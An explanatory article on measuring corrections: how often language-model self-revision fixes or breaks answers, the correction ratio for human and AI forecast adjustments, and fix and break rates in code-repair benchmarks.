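If revision helps some answers and hurts others, a gate can select which ones to revise. Zhang's gates are small statistical models that use features of the first answer, such as its format, its length and the model's confidence in it. Because they run before the revision, they can also save the computation of a second pass. To be useful, a gate must do better than both revising nothing and revising everything. The table shows the percentage of right answers under each policy.

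| | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Adding the gate made revision helpful rather than harmful for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama, gated revision scored 26 points higher than the unrevised answers but only 0.6 points higher than revision without the gate, so comparing it only with the unrevised answers would overstate the gate's effect. On Corr2Cause, the gates blocked too many fixes, and Qwen3-Coder lost its entire 27.6-point gain from revision.

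Zhang also had software choose among the three policies for each model and task, and the chosen policy still scored below the unrevised answers in 10 of 82 cases. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show, for every model, that the test questions were separate from those used to build the gate.

Another kind of gate flags answers that look wrong and sends only those back. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) works out how accurate the flags must be. If a share π of the flagged answers are wrong, retrying them produces a net gain when π·f > (1 − π)·b, where the fix rate f and the break rate b are both measured on the flagged answers. The break-even share is therefore b/(f + b).

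In that paper's training run, retrying fixed 16.1 percent of the flagged wrong answers and broke 76.5 percent of the flagged right ones. At least 82.6 percent of the flagged answers therefore had to be wrong for retrying to fix more answers than it broke. On the test questions, the threshold was 85.9 percent and 87.6 percent of the flagged answers were wrong, but none of the retry policies differed significantly from keeping the first answers. Doubling the fix rate to 24.5 percent would have gained 66 questions, or 5.0 points. By the same arithmetic, a perfect detector with the same 540 retries would have gained about as many, because the model could fix only about one in eight of the wrong answers it retried.

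### When a break costs more than a fix is worth

Accuracy gives a fix and a break equal weight. That is reasonable when only the final answers matter and every error is equally serious, but often some errors are worse than others. When a system labels medical scans, for example, ten fixes that each remove a false alarm may not make up for one break that relabels a correctly identified tumour as healthy tissue.

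Zhang gives a formula for such cases:

net value = share fixed − λ · share broken − η · cost of revising

Here both shares are of all answers, λ is the number of fixes needed to make up for one break, and η is the weight given to the extra computation. If η is 0, revising is worthwhile when f > λ · p/(1 − p) · b, which means there must be more than λ fixes for every break. Llama-3.1-8B made 381 fixes and 44 breaks on GSM8K, so its revisions were worthwhile unless a break was at least 8.7 times as bad as a fix was good. Zhang's comparisons all set λ to 1 and η to 0, so a gate that looks best in them might not be best for the scans.

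### Revising more than once

Some systems revise an answer repeatedly. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat this as a two-state Markov process. The two states are right and wrong, and the chance of moving between them depends only on the answer's present state. After one more round, the right answers consist of those that survived and those that the round fixed:

new accuracy = p·(1 − b) + (1 − p)·f

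Accuracy stops changing when the number of fixes equals the number of breaks. Setting the new accuracy equal to p gives

long-run accuracy = f/(f + b)

If L is this long-run accuracy and p₀ is the starting accuracy, the accuracy after t rounds is L + (1 − f − b)ᵗ · (p₀ − L). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had derived the same result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, using the share of right answers that stay right, 1 − b, instead of the break rate.

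With Self-Refine's rates of 17.3 and 4.5 percent, the long-run accuracy is 17.3/21.8, or 79.4 percent. Treating each use of Self-Refine as one round, the formula gives these percentages of right answers:

| Start | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.2 | 50.3 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 68.5 | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| 95.0 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 83.9 | 80.7 | 79.4 |

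Both systems approach the same accuracy, one improving and the other getting worse. This long-run accuracy is also the break-even point for a single round, because f > p/(1 − p) · b rearranges to p < f/(f + b). It depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the break rate raises it as much as doubling the fix rate.

Liu and Meng tested repeated revision on mathematics and yes-or-no reasoning questions. The model o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and several others lost accuracy. Only models with break rates below 0.5 percent avoided losses. That cutoff is not a general rule, since Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points in Zhang's study despite a break rate of 19.1 percent. The highest break rate a system can have without losing accuracy depends on its starting accuracy and its fix rate.

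Liu and Meng also changed the instruction so that GPT-4o-mini had to verify its answer first. The model's break rate fell from 2 percent to 0, and its score rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. A 2 percent break rate can lower the score by at most 2 points in a round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. A larger gain would have required more fixes.

The formula assumes that both rates stay the same from round to round. Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models and eight datasets, using one round to predict the next five, and the predictions were close to the measured accuracy. But their procedure showed the model only its latest answer, which favors the assumption. A system that keeps the whole history in its context might become less likely to change its answer, or start alternating between two answers.

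The fix rate can also fall because the easy errors get fixed first. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 have a 60 percent chance of being fixed in each round and the other 50 can't be fixed at all. The first round fixes 30 of the 100. The second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, so the fix rate drops from 30 to 17 percent even though the corrector hasn't changed. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* suggests that real tasks can also differ in how likely their errors are to be fixed. In its tests of GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on repeated program repair, recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task.

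Rates from different correctors are harder still to combine. Reitich had Mistral solve problems with Llama's help and then had Qwen 2.5 check and repair the results. Predictions of the final accuracy, made by multiplying through the two steps' rates from earlier samples, were off by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and 10.7 points on the most complex arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut the errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points. Anyone who chains correctors should therefore score the final answers directly as well as each step.

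### Results for newer models

Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which the shape and layout of pictures and characters stand for words. They compared the first candidate answer in each model's visible reasoning with its final answer, so they measured changes of mind within one attempt and not a separate review. These are the percentages for five of the models:

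| | First answer right | Fix rate | Break rate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 58.4 |

All 11 models finished with higher accuracy than they started with, but the difficulty of the puzzles made that easier. If Qwen had started at 95 percent accuracy and fixed and broken answers at the same rates, it would have lost 4.5 points instead of gaining 8.4. GPT-5.6 Sol broke none of its right answers, but this is weak evidence that it rarely breaks them, because at most 18 of its first answers were right. A model that breaks 10 percent of its right answers would have a 15 percent chance of breaking none of 18.

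In *AstroAlertBench*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify objects in telescope images and then to reconsider 35 cases in which they had reported low confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 improved its accuracy substantially and broke none of its right answers. GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, broke nearly one in five of its right answers, which offset some of its fixes. With so few cases per model, the exact rates are uncertain.

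Whether self-correction helps may depend as much on the task as on the model. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* includes logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, because one can substitute a proposed solution and see whether every condition holds. On these puzzles, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 74 percent of its wrong answers and broke none of its right ones, but it broke 77 percent of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy on the puzzles rose from 97 to 100 percent. Across the subtasks of BBEH, a reasoning benchmark, revision also tended to help more where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), though language models rated how verifiable each subtask was.

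### What right-or-wrong scoring misses

Suppose the answer to a word problem is 120 and a model first gives 100. Right-or-wrong scoring counts an undercorrection to 110, an overcorrection to 150 and a wrong-direction change to 90 the same as leaving the answer at 100. It also counts a break that changes a correct 120 to 121 the same as one that changes it to 12. Multiple-choice tasks may not have these distinctions, because one wrong option is usually no further from the right answer than another.

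Right-or-wrong scoring also hides progress within an answer that stays wrong. Guo and colleagues looked for such progress by rating each stage of a model's reasoning on whether it had the right answer, covered the necessary clues and used them consistently. Depending on the model, 33 to 67 percent of the attempts that explicitly identified a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Doubao 2.1 Pro reached a better line of reasoning 1,084 times but did not adopt it in 653 of those cases.

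Saving the answers as well as their scores recovers some of this information with little extra work. It shows whether a wrong answer stayed the same or became a different wrong answer. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated its reasoning more highly on the second pass but didn't change a single classification, so its break rate of zero can't be used to assess its judgement. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99 percent of turns in the word game Codenames, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. For numerical answers, the saved values can also be used to calculate the direction and size of every change.

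## Numbers: the direction and size of an adjustment

Measuring the direction and size of a change to a forecast requires saving the base forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual outcome.

### The correction ratio

Petropoulos and colleagues define the correction ratio as

β = (adjusted − base) / (actual − base)

A β of 1 means the planner made exactly the right change, a β of 0.5 means half of it, and a negative β means a change in the wrong direction.

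The ratio also gives the effect on accuracy. Let D be the change needed, which is the same as the base forecast's error. The planner changed the forecast by β·D, so the remaining error is D − β·D, or (1 − β)·D. Ignoring signs,

new error = |1 − β| × old error

An adjustment therefore reduces the error whenever β is between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the adjusted forecast is as far off as the base forecast, but in the opposite direction.

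Suppose the software forecasts 600 units and the shop sells 700, so the base forecast is 100 units too low:

| Adjusted forecast | Change made | β | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | +50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 750 | +150 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 850 | +250 | 2.5 | 150 |

The first two planners halved the error, though one adjusted the forecast too little and the other too much. The third also moved it in the right direction, but so far that the error grew by half.

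*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives an example of an adjustment in the wrong direction. The software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and sales turn out to be 580. The correct adjustment was −20, but the planner made one of +50, so β is −2.5 and the error grows 3.5 times, from 20 units to 70.

Raising the forecast from 600 to 650 gave a β of 0.5 when sales were 700 and −2.5 when they were 580. The β for a single adjustment depends partly on luck, and even a well-calibrated planner will sometimes get a negative one, so judging a planner requires data from many adjustments.

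Petropoulos and colleagues divide the possible values into these types:

| β | Type | Error compared with no adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Large wrong-direction change | More than doubled (a "big loss") |
| −1 to 0 | Wrong-direction change | Larger, up to double |
| 0 | No adjustment | The same |
| 0 to 1 | Undershoot | Smaller |
| 1 | Exact | Zero |
| 1 to 2 | Overshoot | Smaller |
| 2 | Overshoot | The same |
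| 2 to 3 | Large overshoot | Larger, up to double |
| Above 3 | Extreme overshoot | More than doubled (a "big loss") |

The cut-offs at −1 and 3 are a convention. The researchers repeated their main analysis with narrower and wider ones and got practically the same results.

### Where the ratio misleads

Because β divides by the base forecast's error, it becomes extreme when that error is small. Suppose the software forecasts 100 units, the planner changes this to 105 and the shop sells 101. Then β is 5, an extreme overshoot and a big loss, although the planner added only 3 units of error. If the planner instead cuts the forecast from 100 to 50 and the shop sells 200, β is only −0.5, but the change adds 50 units of error. Ranking these adjustments by the size of β would therefore put the less harmful one first.

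If the base forecast is exactly right, β is undefined. Petropoulos and colleagues count leaving such a forecast alone as a perfect decision and changing it as a big loss.

Averaging β across adjustments is even worse. If a planner makes two adjustments with β values of −3 and 5, the average is 1, which looks perfect, but each adjustment made the error four times as large. With real data, a few almost exact forecasts can dominate the average.

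Reporting the share of adjustments of each type is safer because a few extreme values can't distort it. The shares show how corrections fail but not how much error the corrections add or remove, which needs a separate measure.

### Forecast value added and average relative error

Companies commonly measure the benefit of adjustments as forecast value added, which is the base forecast's error minus the adjusted forecast's error over the same items. A positive value means the adjustments helped compared with doing nothing. The result can depend on how one averages the errors.

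Many companies use the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by actual sales before averaging. A forecast of 50 for a product that sells 10 has an error of 400 percent, while a forecast of 10 for a product that sells 50 has an error of 80 percent, though both miss by 40 units. The measure therefore penalises high forecasts more than low ones, and a few slow-selling products can determine the result. Partly for these reasons, Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts*, advise against using percentage errors to judge adjustments to individual products.

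Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, propose the average relative mean absolute error instead. For each product, one calculates the average size of the error after adjustment and divides it by the average size before. If product i has this ratio rᵢ over nᵢ forecasts, the overall figure is

average relative error = (r₁ⁿ¹ × r₂ⁿ² × …)^(1/(n₁ + n₂ + …))

This is a geometric mean that gives more weight to products with more forecasts. A value of 0.90 means that adjustments cut the error by 10 percent, and 1.10 means that they raised it by 10 percent. Because the measure averages each product's errors before dividing, a single near-perfect base forecast affects it much less than it affects β. A product whose base forecasts are all nearly perfect can still produce an extreme ratio, so Petropoulos and colleagues also trim the most extreme 2 percent of values.

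The geometric mean matters because an ordinary average of ratios is biased towards finding harm. Suppose a planner adjusts 12 monthly forecasts for each of two products:

| | Average error before | Average error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 40 units | 20 units | 0.5 |
| Product B | 10 units | 20 units | 2.0 |

If adjustments halve the error for one product and double it for another, the error ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that the adjustments raised the error by a quarter. Their geometric mean is 1, because the halving and the doubling cancel out. In *Forecast Error Measures*, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) criticise an older measure, the mean absolute scaled error, for using the arithmetic mean in this way.

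Meanwhile, the average error per product fell from 25 units to 20. That is an improvement for a company that pays for every unit of error, so it should report the error in units or money alongside the relative figure.

### What planners' changes did to the forecasts

Petropoulos and colleagues calculated β for more than 18,000 changes that managers at a multinational pharmaceutical company made to software's monthly sales forecasts between 2004 and 2006. Only 49 percent of the changes reduced the error, and 25.4 percent were big losses. The average relative error was 1.021, so the adjusted forecasts' errors were on average 2.1 percent larger than the software's.

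Their figures imply that about 37 percent of the changes went in the wrong direction, 36 percent undershot or were exact, and 27 percent overshot. About half of the overshoots still helped, so most of the harmful changes were those in the wrong direction. Telling the managers to make smaller changes would have reduced the harm from those changes but would not have corrected their direction.

The managers left only about 2 percent of forecasts unchanged, which suggests that they often adjusted without any special information. Planners at a manufacturer of fast-moving consumer goods did better. Davydenko and colleagues found that the planners' adjustments cut the average error by about 10 percent.

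Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of household products and a retailer. Their data cover more than 60,000 forecasts, but most of these are retail forecasts that nobody changed. The evidence about adjustments comes from fewer than 13,000 changes, which divide as follows (in percent):

| | Undershot | Overshot | Wrong direction |
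|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward changes | 33.6 | 32.0 | 34.4 |
| Manufacturers, downward changes | 46.5 | 25.2 | 28.3 |
| Retailer, upward changes | 17.0 | 32.4 | 50.6 |
| Retailer, downward changes | 46.3 | 33.2 | 20.5 |

In both groups, upward changes were in the wrong direction more often than downward ones. Fildes and Goodwin attribute this to optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. Upward changes were also larger. At the manufacturers, the median increase was 20 percent of the software's forecast and the median cut was 14 percent.

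At the manufacturers, 33 percent of the changes that followed a wrong-direction change also went the wrong way, and among upward changes the figure was 43 percent. This is evidence against the explanation that planners had the direction right but the timing wrong, for instance by expecting a promotion to raise sales a month before it did. If timing were the problem, they should rarely have been wrong again the following month.

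Whether the manufacturers' upward changes did harm depends on the average used. They raised the mean percentage error from 29.1 to 39.6 percent but lowered the median from 20.2 to 17.6 percent. The typical forecast became slightly more accurate, but a minority of very large percentage errors raised the mean. Some of these errors are probably large because sales were low, the weakness of percentage errors that Davydenko and colleagues describe. Downward changes lowered both figures, the mean from 46.9 to 26.6 percent and the median from 20.7 to 15.7 percent.

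Fildes and Goodwin report that the manufacturers' adjustments improved the mean percentage error by 3.6 points overall, and that without the upward changes the improvement would have been over 20 points. The two figures seem to be averages over different sets of forecasts. The average gain was 3.6 points across all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, and 20.3 points across the 3,392 that were adjusted downward. If the planners had left the other 4,013 forecasts as the software made them, the average gain across all 7,405 would have been about 9.3 points, which is much better than 3.6 but less than half of 20.

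Changes that were large relative to the forecast went the right way more often. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 74 percent of the larger half and 55 percent of the smaller half were in the right direction. Even a large change can be an undershoot. Planners may save large changes for occasions when they have good information. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that many small changes are tweaks by people who want to show they are doing their job. Such changes do little harm, but they take time. The pharmaceutical company in their study held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

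A positive forecast value added may also reflect a poor software forecast more than the planner's skill. When the retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut the mean percentage error from 40.9 to 28.5 percent. A naive forecast that repeated the latest sales figure, a redo baseline that takes very little work, would have cut it to 24.5 percent.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, reanalysing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, though this varied somewhat between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward adjustments typically helped, especially large ones. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Correcting the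 adjusted forecasts for their usual bias improved them, which suggests that some of the planners' errors were predictable.

### Big losses that repeat

At the pharmaceutical company that Petropoulos and colleagues studied, 32.7 percent of the changes that followed a big loss were themselves big losses, compared with 23.0 percent of other changes. After a big loss, the adjusted forecasts were 14 percent worse than the software's, and 33 percent worse when the change was very large.

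After forecasting far too high, managers tended to make another large change in the same direction the next month. The researchers considered whether managers were waiting for an event that came late, such as a delayed promotion. If so, the software's forecasts, which did not account for the event, should have had unusually large errors once it arrived. But after two big losses in a row, the software's errors were smaller than usual. The researchers conclude that managers kept acting on unreliable information even when the sales figures contradicted it.

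Differences between products may also explain some of the repetition. A big loss is an adjustment that more than doubles the base error, which is easier when the base error is small. If the software forecasts some products well every month, ordinary adjustments to those forecasts will often count as big losses, month after month. The software's average error, scaled to each product, was smaller after two big losses (1.11) than overall (1.31). Comparing each product with its own history, and measuring the added error in units, would help separate the two explanations.

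Petropoulos and colleagues also found that ignoring the managers' changes in the month after a big loss lowered the average relative error from 1.021 to 0.989, and that averaging the managers' figure with the software's in those months lowered it to 0.981. Both rules affect only about a quarter of the forecasts. The researchers tested them on the same data in which they had found the pattern, so the gain on new forecasts is likely to be smaller.

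### Scoring a stock level as a sales forecast

In the four-company study, the retailer's upward changes raised the mean percentage error from 32 to 65 percent, and 83 percent of the changes were either too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock the shops would need to avoid running out, rather than predicting sales.

For example, the software might forecast sales of 500 units and a planner might enter 550, enough to cover all but unusually high demand. If the shops then sell 510, β is 5 and the change counts as an extreme overshoot, even though 550 may have been a sensible stock level. Scoring a stock level against sales creates false overcorrections, and these would be more common with planners who were more careful to avoid running out.

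One way to score a stock level is to count how often sales exceed it. If the retailer wants enough stock in 95 percent of weeks, sales should exceed the planner's figure in about 5 percent of them. Another is to add up what the errors cost. Suppose each unit of missing stock costs 4 dollars in lost profit and each surplus unit costs 1 dollar to store:

| Sales | Cost of stocking 500 | Cost of stocking 550 |
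|---|---|---|
| 490 | $10 | $60 |
| 510 | $40 | $40 |
| 530 | $120 | $20 |

Raising the figure to 550 pays off if the shops sell more than 510 units, but it reduces the size of the error only if they sell more than 525.

Unequal costs change the range of β that helps. Let u be the cost of each unit by which a figure is too low and o the cost of each unit by which it is too high. If the base figure is too low by D units, leaving it alone costs u·D. An overshoot leaves it too high by (β − 1)·D units, which costs o·(β − 1)·D. The overshoot is therefore cheaper as long as

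β < 1 + u/o

If each unit costs 4 dollars when the figure is too low (u) and 1 dollar when it is too high (o), raising a base figure that is too low helps until the change reaches 1 + u/o, or 5, times the change needed. When the base figure is too high, the limit for cutting it is 1 + o/u, or 1.25, times the change needed. The usual limit of 2 applies when the two costs are equal. Whatever the costs, a change in the right direction that is too small still helps, and a change in the wrong direction hurts.

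Even so, the retailer's planners called their figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake them for expected sales. The planners had never worked out what risk of running out of stock was acceptable, and nobody had checked whether their changes led to too much or too little of it. The safety-margin explanation also fits their upward changes better than their downward ones. After a downward change, the median figure was 3.6 percent below actual sales, which is not what one would expect from someone adding a safety margin.

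Running out of medicine is also worse than holding too much, so the managers at the pharmaceutical company may have had a similar reason to aim high. Petropoulos and colleagues doubt that this explains the big losses. A steady preference for extra stock should produce moderate increases month after month, but these managers occasionally made very large changes and often lowered forecasts.

### Changing forecasts made by AI

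Most of these studies involved fairly simple forecasting software, which often did not account for promotions or weather. Newer systems do, so a planner has less to add.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) studied 30 million daily forecasts that an AI system made for products in a large European retailer's shops. Planners often made large increases to the forecasts, and these were often inaccurate. Their large cuts were rarer and more accurate. On average, their changes didn't improve accuracy. According to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university of two of the researchers, planners changed about 5 percent of the forecasts and improved half of those.

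The summary also describes planners correcting for weather or a discount that the AI system had already included. Suppose a shop usually sells 100 units a day and a discount adds about 30. Simple software ignores the discount and forecasts 100. The planner adds 30, the shop sells 132, and β is 0.94, which is almost perfect. After the company installs an AI system, the base forecast is 130. If the planner adds 30 out of habit and the shop again sells 132, β is 15 and the adjustment raises the error from 2 units to 28. The planner's estimate of the discount was equally good both times. A company that replaces its forecasting system should tell its planners what the new one includes and should not assume their old record still applies.

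When planners had information about local events or competitors that was not in the system, the chance that their change improved the forecast rose to more than 70 percent.

Planners may also react differently to a forecast because it comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, describe two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer moving from a traditional model to an AI system. People made larger changes after poor forecasts when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even when both systems performed equally well. They made smaller changes as a system improved. The larger changes aren't necessarily overcorrections, since they could bring β closer to 1 if planners normally undershoot.

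Some companies have a supervisor choose between the AI system's forecast and the planner's. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) tested this arrangement in two experiments in *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*. When supervisors learned only how often adjustments helped overall, their choices were overoptimistic and pulled towards the average. The researchers then gave them separate success rates by the direction and size of the adjustment. Supervisors used the guidance more when it was more detailed, provided the success rates were far apart.

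Separate rates by direction and size are useful because an overall rate can hide differences between them. If half of all changes help, a supervisor has no reason to prefer the original or the adjusted forecast. But if 70 percent of large cuts help and only 35 percent of large increases do, it is reasonable to accept large cuts and reject large increases.

### An experiment with random assignment

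In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) tested how much human involvement helps an AI forecasting system. They worked with a multinational consumer goods supplier that sells through a large Chinese online retailer. The forecasting process had six steps, such as estimating regional demand and weighing the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements. The AI worked alone on 873, people could intervene at the two main steps for 746, and they could intervene at all six for 269. The last group was small because the 15 forecasters had limited time.

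The table gives the average forecast errors after 50 weeks, where 0.50 means 50 percent. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| | AI alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |
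| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |

Full human involvement more than doubled the forecast error for new products, both 2 and 13 weeks ahead. For established products, it halved the error 13 weeks ahead but made no significant difference 2 weeks ahead, where limited involvement worked best. Revilla and colleagues suggest that forecasters can use their experience when a product has a long sales history, but tend to see patterns in noise when the history is short.

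The 13-week results are harder to interpret than the others because it is unclear from the measure's description whether it is a percentage error or the ratio of forecast to actual sales. If it is a ratio, the best value is 1, not 0, and a fall from 1.59 to 0.78 might mean forecasts went from too high to too low. All the figures also come from a single week in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted Chinese retail.

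Random assignment makes it unlikely that people got the easier products. But the experiment compares whole arrangements, so it can't show whether the forecasters did harm by adjusting in the wrong direction or by adjusting too much. If the company had saved the forecast the AI system would have made alone for every product, the researchers could also have calculated β.

### Language models as adjusters

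Language models can adjust forecasts for holidays, weather or promotions, as human planners do. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe a system at the travel company Trip.com that revises forecasts of daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route. A forecasting model, TimesFM, makes the base forecast from past sales. A language model then looks up holidays and earlier sales, and changes the forecast for particular dates. It can't overwrite the base forecast, so both versions can be scored once the sales figures arrive. It is also instructed to skip a revision if the base forecast already reflects the event, which guards against the double counting seen among human planners.

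TimesFM did not predict the fall in sales during the 2026 Spring Festival, and the language model's revisions cut the average error for that holiday by 88 percent. Over 126 days, they cut the average error by 29 percent, but Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had the holiday dates, did slightly better over the same period without any revision. The language model's advantage was during the holidays. These results come from one route, so they show that large gains are possible but not how often to expect them.

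A broader test comes from Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *JudgeCast*, who used seven datasets of electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. Their system works in four stages:

1. A forecasting model, Chronos-2, makes a base forecast from past values alone.
2. A language model, GPT-5 mini, looks at other data, such as expected wind power, and judges whether each factor should push the forecast up or down, and how strongly.
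3. It turns these judgements into a numerical change.
4. Once the outcome is known, it tries several alternative judgements and stores the one that would have worked best, provided that it beats the base forecast. It consults these stored cases when it makes later forecasts.

The adjusted forecasts had 2 to 15 percent lower average absolute error than the base forecasts on all seven datasets. The geometric mean of the seven ratios of adjusted to base error is 0.92, an overall reduction of 8 percent. Squared errors, which give large misses more weight, fell by 6 to 29 percent, so much of the benefit came from reducing the largest errors.

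The stored cases mattered. In one variation, the system kept its original judgement whenever the resulting change had improved the forecast, without looking for a better judgement. Its squared error on the shop sales data was then 59 percent higher than the base forecast's. Past successes were evidently a poor guide when the system hadn't checked for better alternatives.

Kwon and colleagues also gave the extra data directly to Chronos-2, so that it could make a new forecast with the same information. This is a redo baseline. They repeated the test with one of the two extra data series shifted by 12 hours, to imitate unreliable information. The table gives the squared errors:

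| | Base forecast | Adjusted forecast | New forecast with the extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic prices, correct data | 25.1 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Nordic prices, shifted data | 25.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| German prices, correct data | 224.2 | 158.7 | 73.2 |
| German prices, shifted data | 224.2 | 186.0 | 195.9 |

A new forecast was much better than an adjustment when the data was correct, especially for German prices, but worse when the data was shifted. On three further datasets, giving Chronos-2 the extra data made its forecasts worse, while the language model's adjustments improved them slightly. A company with useful extra data should therefore try putting it into the forecasting model before paying for a second model to make corrections.

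Kwon and colleagues identified three main kinds of failure in the system's results on prices from an American electricity market. They gave an example of each but didn't report how often each kind occurred.

- **Incorrect direction.** The system moves the forecast away from the outcome, so β is negative. Similar past cases generally supported the change, though less consistently than usual.
- **Unnecessary adjustment.** The base forecast was already close to the outcome and the change made it worse. Here β is extreme or undefined, and its sign depends on which side of the outcome the base forecast happened to be, so the error in the original units is more informative.
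- **Missed reversal.** The forecast covers 24 hours, and the change needed switches direction partway through, while the system keeps adjusting the same way.

Scoring a whole day at once can hide a missed reversal. Suppose prices turn out 10 dollars above the base forecast for 12 hours and 10 dollars below it for the next 12, and the system adds 10 dollars to the forecast throughout. In the first half of the day β is 1, a perfect correction, and in the second half it is −1, which doubles the error. The average absolute error over the day is 10 dollars both before and after the adjustment. Calculating β for each hour shows when the adjustment stopped helping.

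## Code: tests passed and lines changed

A repair can remove a bug but break other parts of the program, so benchmarks for code repair use two sets of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the faulty program and should pass after the repair. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the faulty program and should still pass afterwards. Programmers also call these regression tests, because a regression is a new fault in something that used to work.

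### What the two sets of tests measure

A buggy program is already wrong as a whole, so here a break means that a pass-to-pass test fails after the repair. The possible results are:

| Fail-to-pass tests | Pass-to-pass tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | All pass | A fix, possibly with unneeded edits (overcorrection) |
| All pass | Some fail | The bug is gone, but the repair broke something else |
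| Some pass | All pass | A partial fix (undercorrection) |
| None pass | All pass | No measurable progress |
| Some or all fail | Some fail | The bug remains, and the repair broke something else |

A single pass-or-fail score counts all of these except the first as failures. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* examined failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2 percent of them, the model fixed every original bug but introduced a new one. In 31.4 percent, it missed a bug but made no unneeded edits, and in 29.4 percent it made both mistakes.

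The share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass is a fix rate, and the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail is a break rate. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several code repositories, reports results on both kinds of test for seven combinations of model and coding agent. A GPT model running in the Codex agent passed 81.7 percent of the fail-to-pass tests and 98.8 percent of the pass-to-pass tests. A Gemini model in another agent passed 97.2 percent of the pass-to-pass tests but only 8.7 percent of the fail-to-pass tests. An agent that changed nothing would pass every pass-to-pass test, so a low break rate means little without the fix rate. *FeatureArc* (2026) deals with this by counting regressions only in runs where the requested features work.

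A percentage of tests can also make breaks look rarer than they are. In one *WideSWE* condition, agents passed 98.63 percent of 18,051 pass-to-pass tests, which leaves about 247 failures across 89 tasks. Those failures could all come from a few tasks or be spread across most of them. The share of tasks with at least one break is more useful to someone deciding whether to merge a patch.

When agents fail at editing existing code, they have often broken something that worked before. In *TensorBench* (2026), regressions occurred in 44.1 percent of Codex 5.3's failures and 65.4 percent of Gemini 3.1's. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same code, each in a new conversation. Regressions made up 37 to 55 percent of the first failures, depending on the model. In 1,111 of the 1,251 cases where an existing test failed, the test came from an earlier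 request in the same series, so the agent had broken something it had built itself. For example, GPT-5.6 checked the project's history before redesigning a feature, concluded that because the feature was new there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and broke two tests from its own previous work.

### Extra help that broke working programs

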